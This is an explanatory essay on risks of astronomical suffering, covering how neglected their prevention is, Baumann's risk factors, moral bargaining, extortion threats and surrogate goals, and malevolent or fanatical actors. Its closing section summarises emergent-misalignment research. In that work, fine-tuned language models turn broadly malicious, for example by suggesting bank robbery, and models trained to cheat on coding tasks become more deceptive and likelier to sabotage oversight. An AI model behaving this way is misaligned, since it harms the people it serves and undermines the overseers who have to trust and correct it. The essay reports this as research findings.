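# Neglect of s-risk prevention as a risk factor for astronomical suffering

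## What are s-risks, and how few people work on preventing them?

S-risks ("suffering risks" or "risks of astronomical suffering") are risks that the future will contain far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Scenarios range from a permanent dictatorship with advanced technology to an economy that runs on vast numbers of suffering artificial minds. Most writing on s-risks comes from people close to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most.

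Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding, has written much of the introductory literature on s-risks. He also lists risk factors for them, which are not catastrophes themselves but make one more likely or more severe. They include advanced technology, conflict, malevolent actors and the lack of effort to prevent s-risks. Assessing that last factor requires knowing what counts as an s-risk and how much prevention work is already being done.

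Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) has three parts. Part one explains what s-risks are and describes their types. Part two discusses whether to focus on the long-term future, suffering, and worst-case outcomes, and ends with a chapter on cognitive biases. Part three covers risk factors and then remedies: moral advocacy, better politics, and care with emerging technologies. When he announced the book, Baumann wrote that there had been no comprehensive introduction to s-risks, and that longtermist effective altruists, his main audience, somewhat neglected the subject.

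### S-risks and existential risks

Definitions of s-risks vary in what they measure the suffering against. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) says an s-risk would bring suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". He also quotes an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, whose definition instead requires suffering that is significant relative to all the suffering one should expect in the future. According to *‘S-risks’*, a short profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, many people in practice use the word for outcomes worse than human extinction. These definitions can classify the same outcome differently. A mostly happy civilisation on thousands of planets might contain more suffering than all of history and still strike most people as much better than extinction.

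An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Baumann's FAQ sets the two ideas against each other with an example for each combination:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | An empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | A utopian future |

If humanity dies out and leaves an empty universe, its potential is lost but nobody suffers. Conversely, a civilisation could flourish by its own standards and still contain astronomical suffering if it ran on suffering subroutines, which are useful computations that resemble the brain processes behind pain closely enough to be painful. Baumann also allows for reading "potential" to mean a future free of severe suffering, which would make every s-risk an existential risk by definition.

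On any reading of the term, keeping humanity alive does not by itself prevent s-risks, since most of them require a future with many beings. Human extinction would not always prevent them either. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system that had wiped out humanity might keep developing technology, and animals or digital minds could still suffer as a result.

### Three types

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes a great deal of suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Factory farming is the precedent. People want cheap animal products, the cheapest way to make them keeps animals in miserable conditions, and those who benefit are either indifferent or unwilling to pay for a kinder method. Baumann (2017) concludes that technological capacity and indifference are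 enough to cause a moral catastrophe, even without malice. He sees the same combination in artificial minds, if they turn out to be possible, because they would be economically useful, people could create them in huge numbers, and they might be so alien that few would empathise with them.

Factory farming is a precedent for s-risks but is too small to be one itself. Baumann requires an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, or roughly a thousandfold at minimum. Settling other planets or building cheap artificial minds could increase suffering that much.

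Agential s-risks come from someone who intends harm. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann gives the example of a future Hitler who sets up a permanent, worldwide totalitarian regime, perhaps with advanced technology. The motive could be sadism, hatred of another group or vengeance. It could also be strategic, as when one side in an escalating conflict threatens a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield.

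Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and if such life were common on many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If humans had brought the animals there, the suffering would count as incidental instead. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

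He presents all of these as informed guesses. They might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, just as a medieval scholar listing future dangers would have missed the atomic bomb.

### Two objections to the definition

In *Review of the book*, Mat Rozas (2023), of the University of Santiago de Compostela, agrees with most of Baumann's book but not with its definition of s-risks. Rozas objects that there is no clear point at which a bad future becomes an s-risk. Hurting a finger tomorrow is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering that spreads through the galaxy is, but the cases in between are unclear. Rozas asks whether the rise of industrial animal farming was an s-risk that came true. It was not by Baumann's definition, which Rozas finds too restrictive. Rozas proposes calling any possible future an s-risk if it may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

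"Substantial" is no more precise than "astronomical", so the proposal lowers the threshold without making it any clearer. Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that he does not think the exact amount is very important. But a lower threshold would greatly change the estimate of neglect, because factory farming would become an s-risk that has already happened, and the people who fight it would count as working on s-risks. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, around a trillion animals a year die in factory farms, and philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending the practice. That spending is small relative to the harm, but it is more than a hundred times what the specialised s-risk groups spend.

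Rozas also objects to adding up total suffering. Suppose humanity spreads through the universe and an enormous number of sentient beings all have amazing lives, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation lasting some minutes. Their combined discomfort could exceed all the suffering in history, in which case Baumann's definition would class this future as a very serious s-risk. One could instead measure average well-being or count the lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but Rozas concedes that these approaches have unpalatable implications too. For instance, if we used the average, a civilisation could make up for a billion tortured lives by adding enough happy ones.

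A simpler fix was available before the book came out. In the talk printed as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel defined an s-risk as one that would bring about *severe* suffering on a cosmic scale. If "severe" describes what each individual experiences, this definition excludes Rozas's happy universe, though it still needs a threshold for how bad an experience must be. The change would not affect the measure of neglect, because the people who work on s-risks already have severe suffering in mind.

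### People and money

80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. This figure is an impression, not based on a list of names, and comes from a profile dated September 2022. The 80,000 Hours topic archive, which runs to September 2026, lists no later profile.

Baumann's FAQ lists only two groups that focus explicitly on s-risks: his own and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that concentrates on advanced AI.

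His own organisation is tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) told prospective donors that its yearly budget has historically been around $125,000, and that it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 after growing from three people to seven. One reader wondered how seven people could live on that, since some organisations would pay as much to a single employee. A co-founder answered that many of the staff work part-time, making around five full-time posts in total, that pay is moderate, and that the co-founder needs no regular salary. All the money comes from individual donors. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set out to raise $200,000, the first half of which would only be enough to keep key staff.

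The Center on Long-Term Risk is more than ten times as large. It spent £2.36 million in 2024, according to *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, a record published by the Charity Commission for England and Wales. Its income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024. The median projection in its *CLR Budget 2024* put core spending at about $2.9 million, more than half of it for employees. Together the two groups spend a little over $3 million a year.

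With so few people, a couple of departures can hold up a whole line of work. Jesse Clifton, executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the empirical research. The charity's *Transparency* page lists several institutional funders, so money was not the only constraint. The field recruits through community building, but the charity's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) records that staff departures in 2024 and 2025 badly disrupted this work and that most of it was given a lower priority. The summer fellowship drew record applications and took four people. For 2026 the charity appealed for $400,000 to pay for one to three more empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and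 computing costs.

80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and keeping them in check if they do not). That is at least twenty times the estimate for s-risks, though the two figures come from different years and some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk could be counted in both. 80,000 Hours adds that for many other risks the number is "in the tens", so s-risks are not the only risks this neglected.

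### What the head count leaves out

The figure of 50 covers only people who work explicitly on s-risks, but much other work could also reduce them. In 2025, for example, the Center on Long-Term Risk studied "emergent misalignment", in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously more generally. The charity considers malicious AI personas especially worrying for s-risks, and its staff collaborated on the original paper. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic then did follow-up work. The 50 probably doesn't include these researchers, but they are working on an s-risk if the charity is right about the danger.

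The same goes for efforts at international cooperation and for research on how AI systems interact, which might keep conflicts between them from escalating. Baumann says Animal Ethics and the Sentience Institute contribute indirectly by trying to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Research on digital minds is relevant to the artificial version of factory farming. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research organisation that works across many causes, planned a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and hoped to expand its work on AI cognition and digital minds. Only part of that budget would go to digital minds, but the total is more than twice what the two s-risk groups spend together.

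It is hard to say how much of this work to count. 80,000 Hours cautions that only some of the work in these neighbouring fields is among the best ways to reduce s-risks. A campaign for larger cages helps hens now but may do little for artificial minds in 300 years, while a campaign that changes how people think about sentience might do more. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the two kinds of work, so the true number of people contributing is somewhere between a few dozen and several thousand. This uncertainty matters for any claim that neglect raises the risk, because a lack of protection would make s-risks more likely, and people who have never heard the term can still provide protection.

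### Why so few?

Baumann's explanations are mostly psychological. In his introductory essay, he writes that s-risks rest on abstract considerations about the far future, which do not move people emotionally. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he adds that the subject is unpleasant and can be stressful to think about, and that in his experience it makes poor dinner conversation. So people avoid thinking about it, much as they avoid thinking about atrocities happening now.

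He also blames wishful thinking. Everyone would like s-risks to be extremely unlikely and the future to go well by default, so it is easy to believe both. Another cause is scope neglect, which means that people's feelings do not grow with the number of individuals suffering. One suffering individual can move people more than a hypothetical trillion. Baumann mentions a related bias, by which helping 10 out of 10 feels more satisfying than helping 11 out of 1,000. When his interviewer suggested that people also round small probabilities down to zero, he was less convinced, since people sometimes talk too much about very unlikely catastrophes. He gives the most weight to the tendency to look away.

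These explanations are plausible, but he offers them as an interpretation and cites no experiment on attitudes to s-risks. Scope neglect and wishful thinking should also keep people away from extinction risks, yet around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so these biases alone can't explain why fewer people work on s-risks. One reason specific to s-risks might be that extreme suffering is probably harder to contemplate than an empty planet. Another possible reason, which comes from his essay and has little to do with bias, is that people who care about the long run often aim for a utopian outcome and put their effort there.

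Baumann told the interviewer that it might be "a bit arrogant" to call everyone else biased, and that others may have legitimate reasons. He said people could also be biased toward s-risks, because science-fiction scenarios are more exciting than practical work. He added that s-risks may be very unlikely, or there may be nothing anyone can do about them. 80,000 Hours gives similar reasons for ranking s-risks below its top priorities. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them. It also says that it is hard to know, because there is so little research on s-risks.

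## How would a lack of prevention make s-risks more likely?

Baumann explains risk factors by comparing s-risks with illness. A poor diet makes several diseases more likely, so people can protect their health by eating better without knowing which disease they would otherwise have developed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, an early version of his list, he gives a similar example from disaster planning: bad governance can increase the damage from a disaster by hampering the response, even though it does not cause the disaster itself.

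He prefers this approach over studying individual scenarios because each one is highly speculative and, as he told the Future of Life Institute, may sound far-fetched. Reducing a risk factor would make many scenarios less likely, including unforeseen ones. It also gives people something more tangible to do. Someone who finds worst-case futures too depressing to think about can work on improving political debate instead.

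Researchers can measure the harm of a medical risk factor such as smoking by comparing smokers with non-smokers. They cannot compare civilisations that tried to prevent s-risks with civilisations that did not, so the claim that neglect is a risk factor depends on reasoning about how societies make decisions.

### Why a little concern might be enough

Baumann assumes that humanity could avert most s-risks if it wanted to. For example, an economy that ran on suffering artificial minds could probably get the same work out of minds that do not suffer, at some extra cost. He concludes that s-risks are far more likely without adequate efforts to prevent them. Since "adequate" efforts are the ones that succeed, this is nearly true by definition, and the more interesting question is how much effort prevention would take.

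In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann thinks preventing s-risks might not take much concern for suffering. He imagines a future with advanced technology in which few people care about suffering but politics produces a fair compromise between different values. Even a low level of concern could then prevent much of the suffering, because the government would try to take everyone's wishes into account and better technology might make suffering easy to avoid. He compares this to better methods of stunning animals before slaughter, which spare them pain without anyone having to give up meat.

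The idea that people who want to reduce suffering can gain by bargaining is older than Baumann's list. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could shape the future, applies the idea to digital minds. Even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, the minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, provided the majority would have to give up little. The essay compares this minority to a collector who owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can still acquire most of the Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because he wants them more than their owners do.

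Baumann worries about neglect because, if a little concern is usually enough to prevent an s-risk, most avoidable s-risks are likely to happen in futures where almost nobody with any influence tries to prevent them.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources, and a minority that cares about artificial minds owns 5 of them. The majority plans to run its economy on minds that suffer, but does not care whether they suffer. Redesigning these minds so that they don't suffer would take 2 units. The minority can offer the majority slightly more than 2 units to make the change, which would leave the majority slightly better off and the minority with almost 3 units.

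If the redesign costs 10 units, the minority cannot pay for all of it even by giving up everything it owns. But if the society can redesign the minds one at a time, 5 units will cover half of them. If the majority mildly dislikes cruelty and would contribute 6 units, the minority can pay the other 4. If research lowers the cost to 4 units, the minority can pay for all of it alone. So making safeguards cheaper can do as much good as persuading more people to care.

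Nobody knows what the real safeguards would cost. Factory farming is a discouraging precedent, because it persists in rich democracies where its opponents are free to campaign, vote and spend money. As Forethought points out, they could in principle pay shops to discount alternatives to animal products, but ending factory farming this way would cost far more than they have. They have won some cheaper reforms, such as larger cages. Cultured meat could change this by making the alternative cheaper. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) considers it quite possible, but far from certain, that the technology will make factory farms obsolete within a century.

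### Four ways prevention can fail

Powerful people may know about an s-risk and be able to prevent it but not care enough to do so, especially if the victims are animals or artificial minds outside their moral circle. They may also fail to prevent it because they have never heard of it.

Prevention can also fail when people try, if their efforts are misguided or become politically tainted. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among the field's problems its association with a narrow range of ethical views and great uncertainty about what to do. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Baumann worried that the ideas could sound crazy if people explain them carelessly, and could then get drawn into the culture war. Repeated false claims that AI systems are sentient may also lead researchers to dismiss the whole subject as wacky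 and ignore the first system that really can suffer.

Even people who care about preventing s-risks and know what to do can fail if institutions are weak. Baumann gives the example of an arms race in which each competitor skimps on safety because it fears losing if it slows down alone, even though all of them might prefer a slower and safer race.

Finally, people can act too late. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk post, humanity tends to deal with risks as they arise. This often works, but some s-risks may be impossible to stop once the suffering has begun. For instance, builders of powerful autonomous AI systems might have to install safeguards in advance.

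Some bargains also have to be made early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. If both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they get, each values this gamble at only 100 units, so both should be glad to agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. People who want to prevent suffering face the same problem if they have some influence now but may lose it later. However, early deals also commit the parties before they have had time to learn and reflect.

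### Few people now, or nobody later?

A lack of prevention would raise the risk directly only if nobody were trying to prevent s-risks when the decisive choices are made. Few people specialise in s-risks today, but somebody may still be trying to prevent them then. If people first build sentient machines in 2080, for example, the protection those machines get will depend on the laws and attitudes at that time.

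Baumann writes that s-risks look highly neglected at first glance, but are less neglected than they seem if future actors can be expected to work on them. In a footnote, he replies that someone may need to ensure that those future actors do care. He also distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from outcomes that only a minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds would consider bad. People have selfish reasons to prevent a future in which overpopulation keeps everyone poor, but not to prevent the suffering of artificial minds, so future effort to prevent that suffering is less certain.

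As a hypothetical example, suppose the probability of astronomical suffering is 2% if nobody tries to prevent it and 0.5% if people do, and there is an 80% chance that they will try. The total probability is then 0.8% (80% of 0.5% plus 20% of 2%). If work done today raises the chance that people try to 90%, the total falls to 0.65%.

The benefit of making prevention efforts more likely depends on how likely they already are and how well they work. If there is a 98% chance that people will try anyway, and trying reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points, making those efforts certain lowers the total risk by only 0.03 points. If trying reduces the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, raising the chance that people try by ten points achieves almost nothing, however few people are working on the problem. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers, so the number of specialists today is weak evidence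 of the size of the risk.

Today's specialists can make future prevention more likely and more effective. Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that the most important task now is to put future people in a better position to reduce s-risks, by building a community and learning more about the subject. The present shortage of specialists therefore matters more if the decisive choices come soon. Many others will have time to take up the work if those choices are two centuries away, but if developers of advanced AI make them within a few years, the people who already understand the problem may be most of those available.

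### When bargaining fails

Bargaining works best when suffering is a side effect that nobody wants, and much less well with someone who wants others to suffer, such as a sadistic dictator. In the example with 100 units, the majority gave up nothing it valued except 2 units of resources, which the minority replaced. A dictator would have to give up the cruelty itself, and might refuse whatever was offered in return. Baumann suggests that enforcing a few basic rules, including a ban on deliberately harming others, could prevent some of the worst outcomes even where few people care about s-risks, though this requires someone strong enough to enforce them.

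The minority also needs something to bargain with. Forethought lists concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to moral trade, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who cares about the right things. Majority rule can also be an obstacle, because a majority could ban something that a minority values highly, even if the minority would gladly offer something in return for permission.

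Deals may also be hard to enforce. *Convergence and Compromise* is optimistic that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad" and easier to negotiate. Forethought's 2026 essay is more cautious, because no higher authority can make two great powers keep their promises, and a country that could dominate the world by breaking an agreement has little reason to fear sanctions. The two sides could try to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. But this works only if each side can monitor the other, as inspections allow under arms-control treaties, and neither can win outright with a single breach. Private deals face other obstacles, since courts may not recognise contracts about a future windfall, and nobody can place the money in escrow before it exists.

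### Threats and surrogate goals

Visible concern about suffering can also make suffering useful as a threat. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animal mistreatment, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he hands them over, she uses them for things he doesn't value. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her.

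This is a serious problem for the argument that safeguards would take few resources. Suppose the minority with 5 units is known to have spent 2 of them to prevent suffering. Someone who could cause the same suffering using a tenth of a unit might then demand 1 unit to refrain, and handing it over would seem worthwhile until the next person made the same demand. In a footnote to his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann acknowledges that more compassion might also increase agential s-risks. Having more people who care would then lower the risk of incidental suffering but could raise the risk of deliberate suffering.

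It is hard to say how large this effect would be. Forethought argues that even a small risk that someone carries out such threats could destroy much of the future's value if, for example, terrible things take fewer resources to create than good things that would outweigh them. In the worst case, the result would be worse than extinction. But Forethought says it has not studied the problem closely, and that little public writing exists because learning about threats can make them more likely.

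Baumann proposed a partial remedy in a 2017 blog post. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, his colleague Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Baumann named it "surrogate goals". An agent that might face threats adopts an additional goal that is meaningless by its original standards. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who does not want to die. She makes herself care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Bob can then get what he wants from her by threatening to make the sphere. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he makes a useless metal sphere and Alice survives.

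Alice may still lose resources to extortion, since she should give in to the new threats as readily as she gave in to the old ones. If she became harder to exploit, Bob might punish her for adopting the new goal by targeting something she originally cared about. The surrogate goal also fails if Bob does not believe that she cares about the sphere. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why this is hard to avoid. People usually infer what someone wants from what they do, but Alice should not waste resources on preventing spheres that nobody is threatening to make. Bob will therefore see plenty of evidence that she wants to live but none that she minds the sphere. He may also know something about his own costs that makes the original threat more attractive. Alice could allow for this by making the new goal easier to threaten, but then she would probably lose more to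 extortion.

Humans cannot easily change what they care about, so instead of using this method directly, the minority in the example would have to bargain through AI systems designed with surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on how to preserve that option. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt this kind of approach by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because early commitments could rule it out. For example, developers might adopt the seemingly sensible rule that an AI system cannot change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also fail unless the system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

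### Prevention that backfires

Well-meant work can also increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in a footnote to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences. The charity says it is developing tools to judge whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse. Baumann's interviewer at the Future of Life Institute gave the example of research on artificial sentience, which people might do to prevent suffering but which could also make artificial minds easier to create. Baumann agreed that people should avoid research with that effect, at least until there is enough moral progress to ensure such minds are treated well.

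Some specialists doubt that anyone can tell which effect will be larger. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Jesse Clifton explained why he resigned as the charity's director. After six years of treating s-risk reduction as the most important thing in the world, he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering. The charity's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors took the argument seriously but thought the work should continue.

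A backlash could easily cancel the benefits of a campaign for s-risk prevention. Suppose a campaign has a two-in-three chance of raising the probability of prevention from 80% to 90%, and a one-in-three chance of provoking hostility that lowers it to 60%. Using the earlier numbers, success reduces the total risk by 0.15 percentage points and failure increases it by 0.3, so the campaign doesn't change the risk on average.

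Baumann accepts that actions can backfire in many ways, and he recommends more research rather than premature action. But he told the Future of Life Institute that treating every effect on the future as a coin toss goes too far. Enlightenment philosophers who argued for democracy and the rule of law could reasonably expect to do good, he said, and they were right. His examples are all people whose ideas turned out well, though, and equally confident reformers have done great harm.

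## What are the other risk factors, and how do they combine?

Besides neglect, Baumann's 2022 list contains advanced technology, conflict and hostility, and malevolent actors. His original 2019 list, in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, had no heading for malevolent actors and treated weak security and polarised values as two separate factors. He probably added the heading because he had written an essay about malevolence with David Althaus in the meantime.

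### Technology and space settlement

Baumann calls technology the simplest risk factor, because a civilisation arguably cannot cause astronomical suffering without it. If software can suffer, its owners could copy it like any other program, and the number of minds would depend mainly on their computing power. Settling space would provide energy and materials for more computers, and room for more people and animals.

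These two effects multiply. Suppose artificial minds allow each star system to hold 1,000 times as many beings as Earth does now, and a civilisation settles 1,000 systems. It would have a million times Earth's present population. Even if only one being in a thousand suffered severely, the victims would number a thousand times Earth's present population.

Space settlement may never happen, but Baumann still counts it as a risk factor because a factor only has to make s-risks more likely or more severe if it does occur. An unlikely factor can also matter a lot on average. If there is a 1% chance of settlement on the scale just imagined, the expected number of beings is about 10,000 times Earth's population, and nearly all of them live in the futures with settlement. The same reasoning applies to happy beings. Technology and space settlement increase how much could go well or badly, and Baumann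 says he does not consider either bad in itself.

Baumann borrows an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn in which a few black balls stand for technologies that make mass destruction easy. Baumann suggests that some technologies, such as simulations detailed enough to contain digital minds, could similarly make it easy to create suffering. But he thinks the order in which people invent things matters less for s-risks than for extinction risks, where a weapon may arrive before the defence against it. S-risks depend mostly on how people behave once they have every possible technology, so delaying one invention would reduce them mainly by giving people more time to prepare.

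*The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book, goes further than Baumann. It argues that humanity should not start any effectively irreversible settlement of space until someone has demonstrated robust ways to limit the resulting suffering. Its author, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Caleb, includes sending microbes to seed life around distant stars, founding colonies that can expand on their own, and launching probes that copy themselves. He thinks settlement within the Solar System may be governable. Nearly everyone would have to comply with his proposal, since a single launch of self-copying probes could be enough to start irreversible settlement, so it depends on good security and cooperation.

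### Conflict and weak security

Hostile groups are less likely to reach compromises that require little sacrifice and could spare artificial minds from suffering. Baumann also expects powerful factions to ignore the moral concerns of others, including warnings about s-risks. Conflicts can escalate until one side causes suffering to hurt the other. Widely divergent values also make it more likely that some group will want to harm others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance. But Baumann notes that people with very different values can still tolerate each other, for instance because they are unsure that their own values are right.

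Even a fairly tolerant civilisation will probably contain some people who want to cause harm, and it needs a way to stop them. The worst case would be a complete breakdown of the rule of law. Policing could also fail in milder ways, such as when surveillance is unreliable or nobody knows how to police powerful AI agents. Baumann concedes that this risk factor might become irrelevant if a single power controlled everything, though earlier conflicts would still have shaped that power.

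Baumann also thinks strong defences may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than strong offensive weapons, which people usually worry about because they tempt each side to strike first. Others cannot deter a regime they cannot attack, so it would be free to torture people or artificial minds inside its own territory. He thinks this situation could well arise if humanity spreads through the universe, since the distances between galaxies might make invasion very difficult.

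North Korea is a small-scale example. In a February 2026 study of ideological fanaticism, David Althaus and co-authors note that the country gets away with severe human rights abuses despite its tiny economy, partly because it has nuclear weapons. They worry that fanatics could permanently hold a small part of the universe in the same way, and that controlling even 1% of it would be enough to cause astronomical suffering.

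However, it is unclear whether strong offence would be better. Suppose a sadistic regime has 1% of the world's military power. If defence is strong, the regime keeps 1% of the territory. If offence is strong, it might have a 1% chance of conquering everything and a 99% chance of losing everything, so its expected share of the future is still 1%. Strong offence could still be better if fear of an attack made the regime less cruel, but this benefit would have to outweigh the suffering caused by the wars.

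### Malevolent actors

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define malevolence by four personality traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own benefit, with little regard for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt.
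- Sadism: taking pleasure in the pain of others.

These traits tend to occur together, and most people have some of them to a slight degree. Althaus and Baumann focus on the few who score very high on at least some of them, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

Such people may be more common among leaders than in the general population. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power, so they try harder to get it, and a willingness to lie and manipulate may help them succeed. Impulsive psychopaths are likely to end up in prison, so the most dangerous of these people probably have good self-control, which can let them pose as selfless public servants for decades.

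In the essay's worst scenario, a malevolent person or a small group, such as the inner circle of an autocratic state, gets control of very advanced AI and uses it to take over the world. If people can live forever as software by then, the dictator need not die and the regime need not face a succession crisis. Nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic impulses. AI alignment would not prevent this outcome, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would carry out the dictator's wishes.

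The historical evidence that malevolent leaders are dangerous is suggestive but not strong. Malevolent autocrats presided over several of the worst atrocities in history, but political instability or extremist ideology may have mattered more than their personalities. Historians may also notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann reply that some autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used their power fairly well, so personality probably makes a difference. They also think malevolent leaders raise the risk of war, reckless decisions and totalitarian rule, but describe the evidence for these links as "fairly weak".

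### Fanaticism

In a 2026 paper, Althaus and his co-authors study ideology instead of personality. They define fanaticism by absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group, and a willingness to use any amount of violence. Fanatics need not be malevolent. Many sincerely believe they are doing good, and some will die for their cause, which a selfish psychopath is unlikely to do.

The authors collected 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and the authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers, and the killings in King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

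Critics objected that the authors had found fanaticism because they counted only intentional deaths. The authors answered that people also kill intentionally for money, territory or strategic advantage, so the result could have been different. They added that intentions are a better guide to the far future, because advanced technology should eliminate hunger and disease but not the desire to hurt people.

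This answers the charge of circularity, but the selection still limits what the table can show. The table leaves out factory farming, which the authors call arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, and in which the suffering is a side effect. It therefore provides evidence about agential s-risks but little about incidental ones. Technology could also remove incidental suffering, but only if somebody cares enough to use it that way. The authors also decided which causes were major, and they acknowledge that some of these judgements are debatable.

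They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries, asking directly about extreme punishment. Only 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. Depending on the country, between 11% and 25% of these supported creating a hell and also said, in answer to other questions, that the punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of people deserve it. They warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable and that online samples do not represent whole countries. Most of these respondents would probably never act on their answers, but the results make it harder to dismiss the desire for endless punishment as rare.

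### Could AI systems become malicious by accident?

AI systems might also become malicious without anyone intending it, as work on emergent misalignment suggests. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in OpenAI's language model GPT-4o after fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned the model separately on each set and then gave it 44 prompts that might bring out malicious behaviour. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. For example, they asked a model trained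 on bad car-maintenance advice to list ten ways to make money quickly, and its first ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including their other traits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four other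 models, and strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

So far the effect seems fragile. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in the insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat, only one of which became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause the effect, although artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that even in affected models, misalignment varies across test questions.

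But developers could miss the problem. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active, although the model still passed their tests. They also found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without becoming malicious in general.

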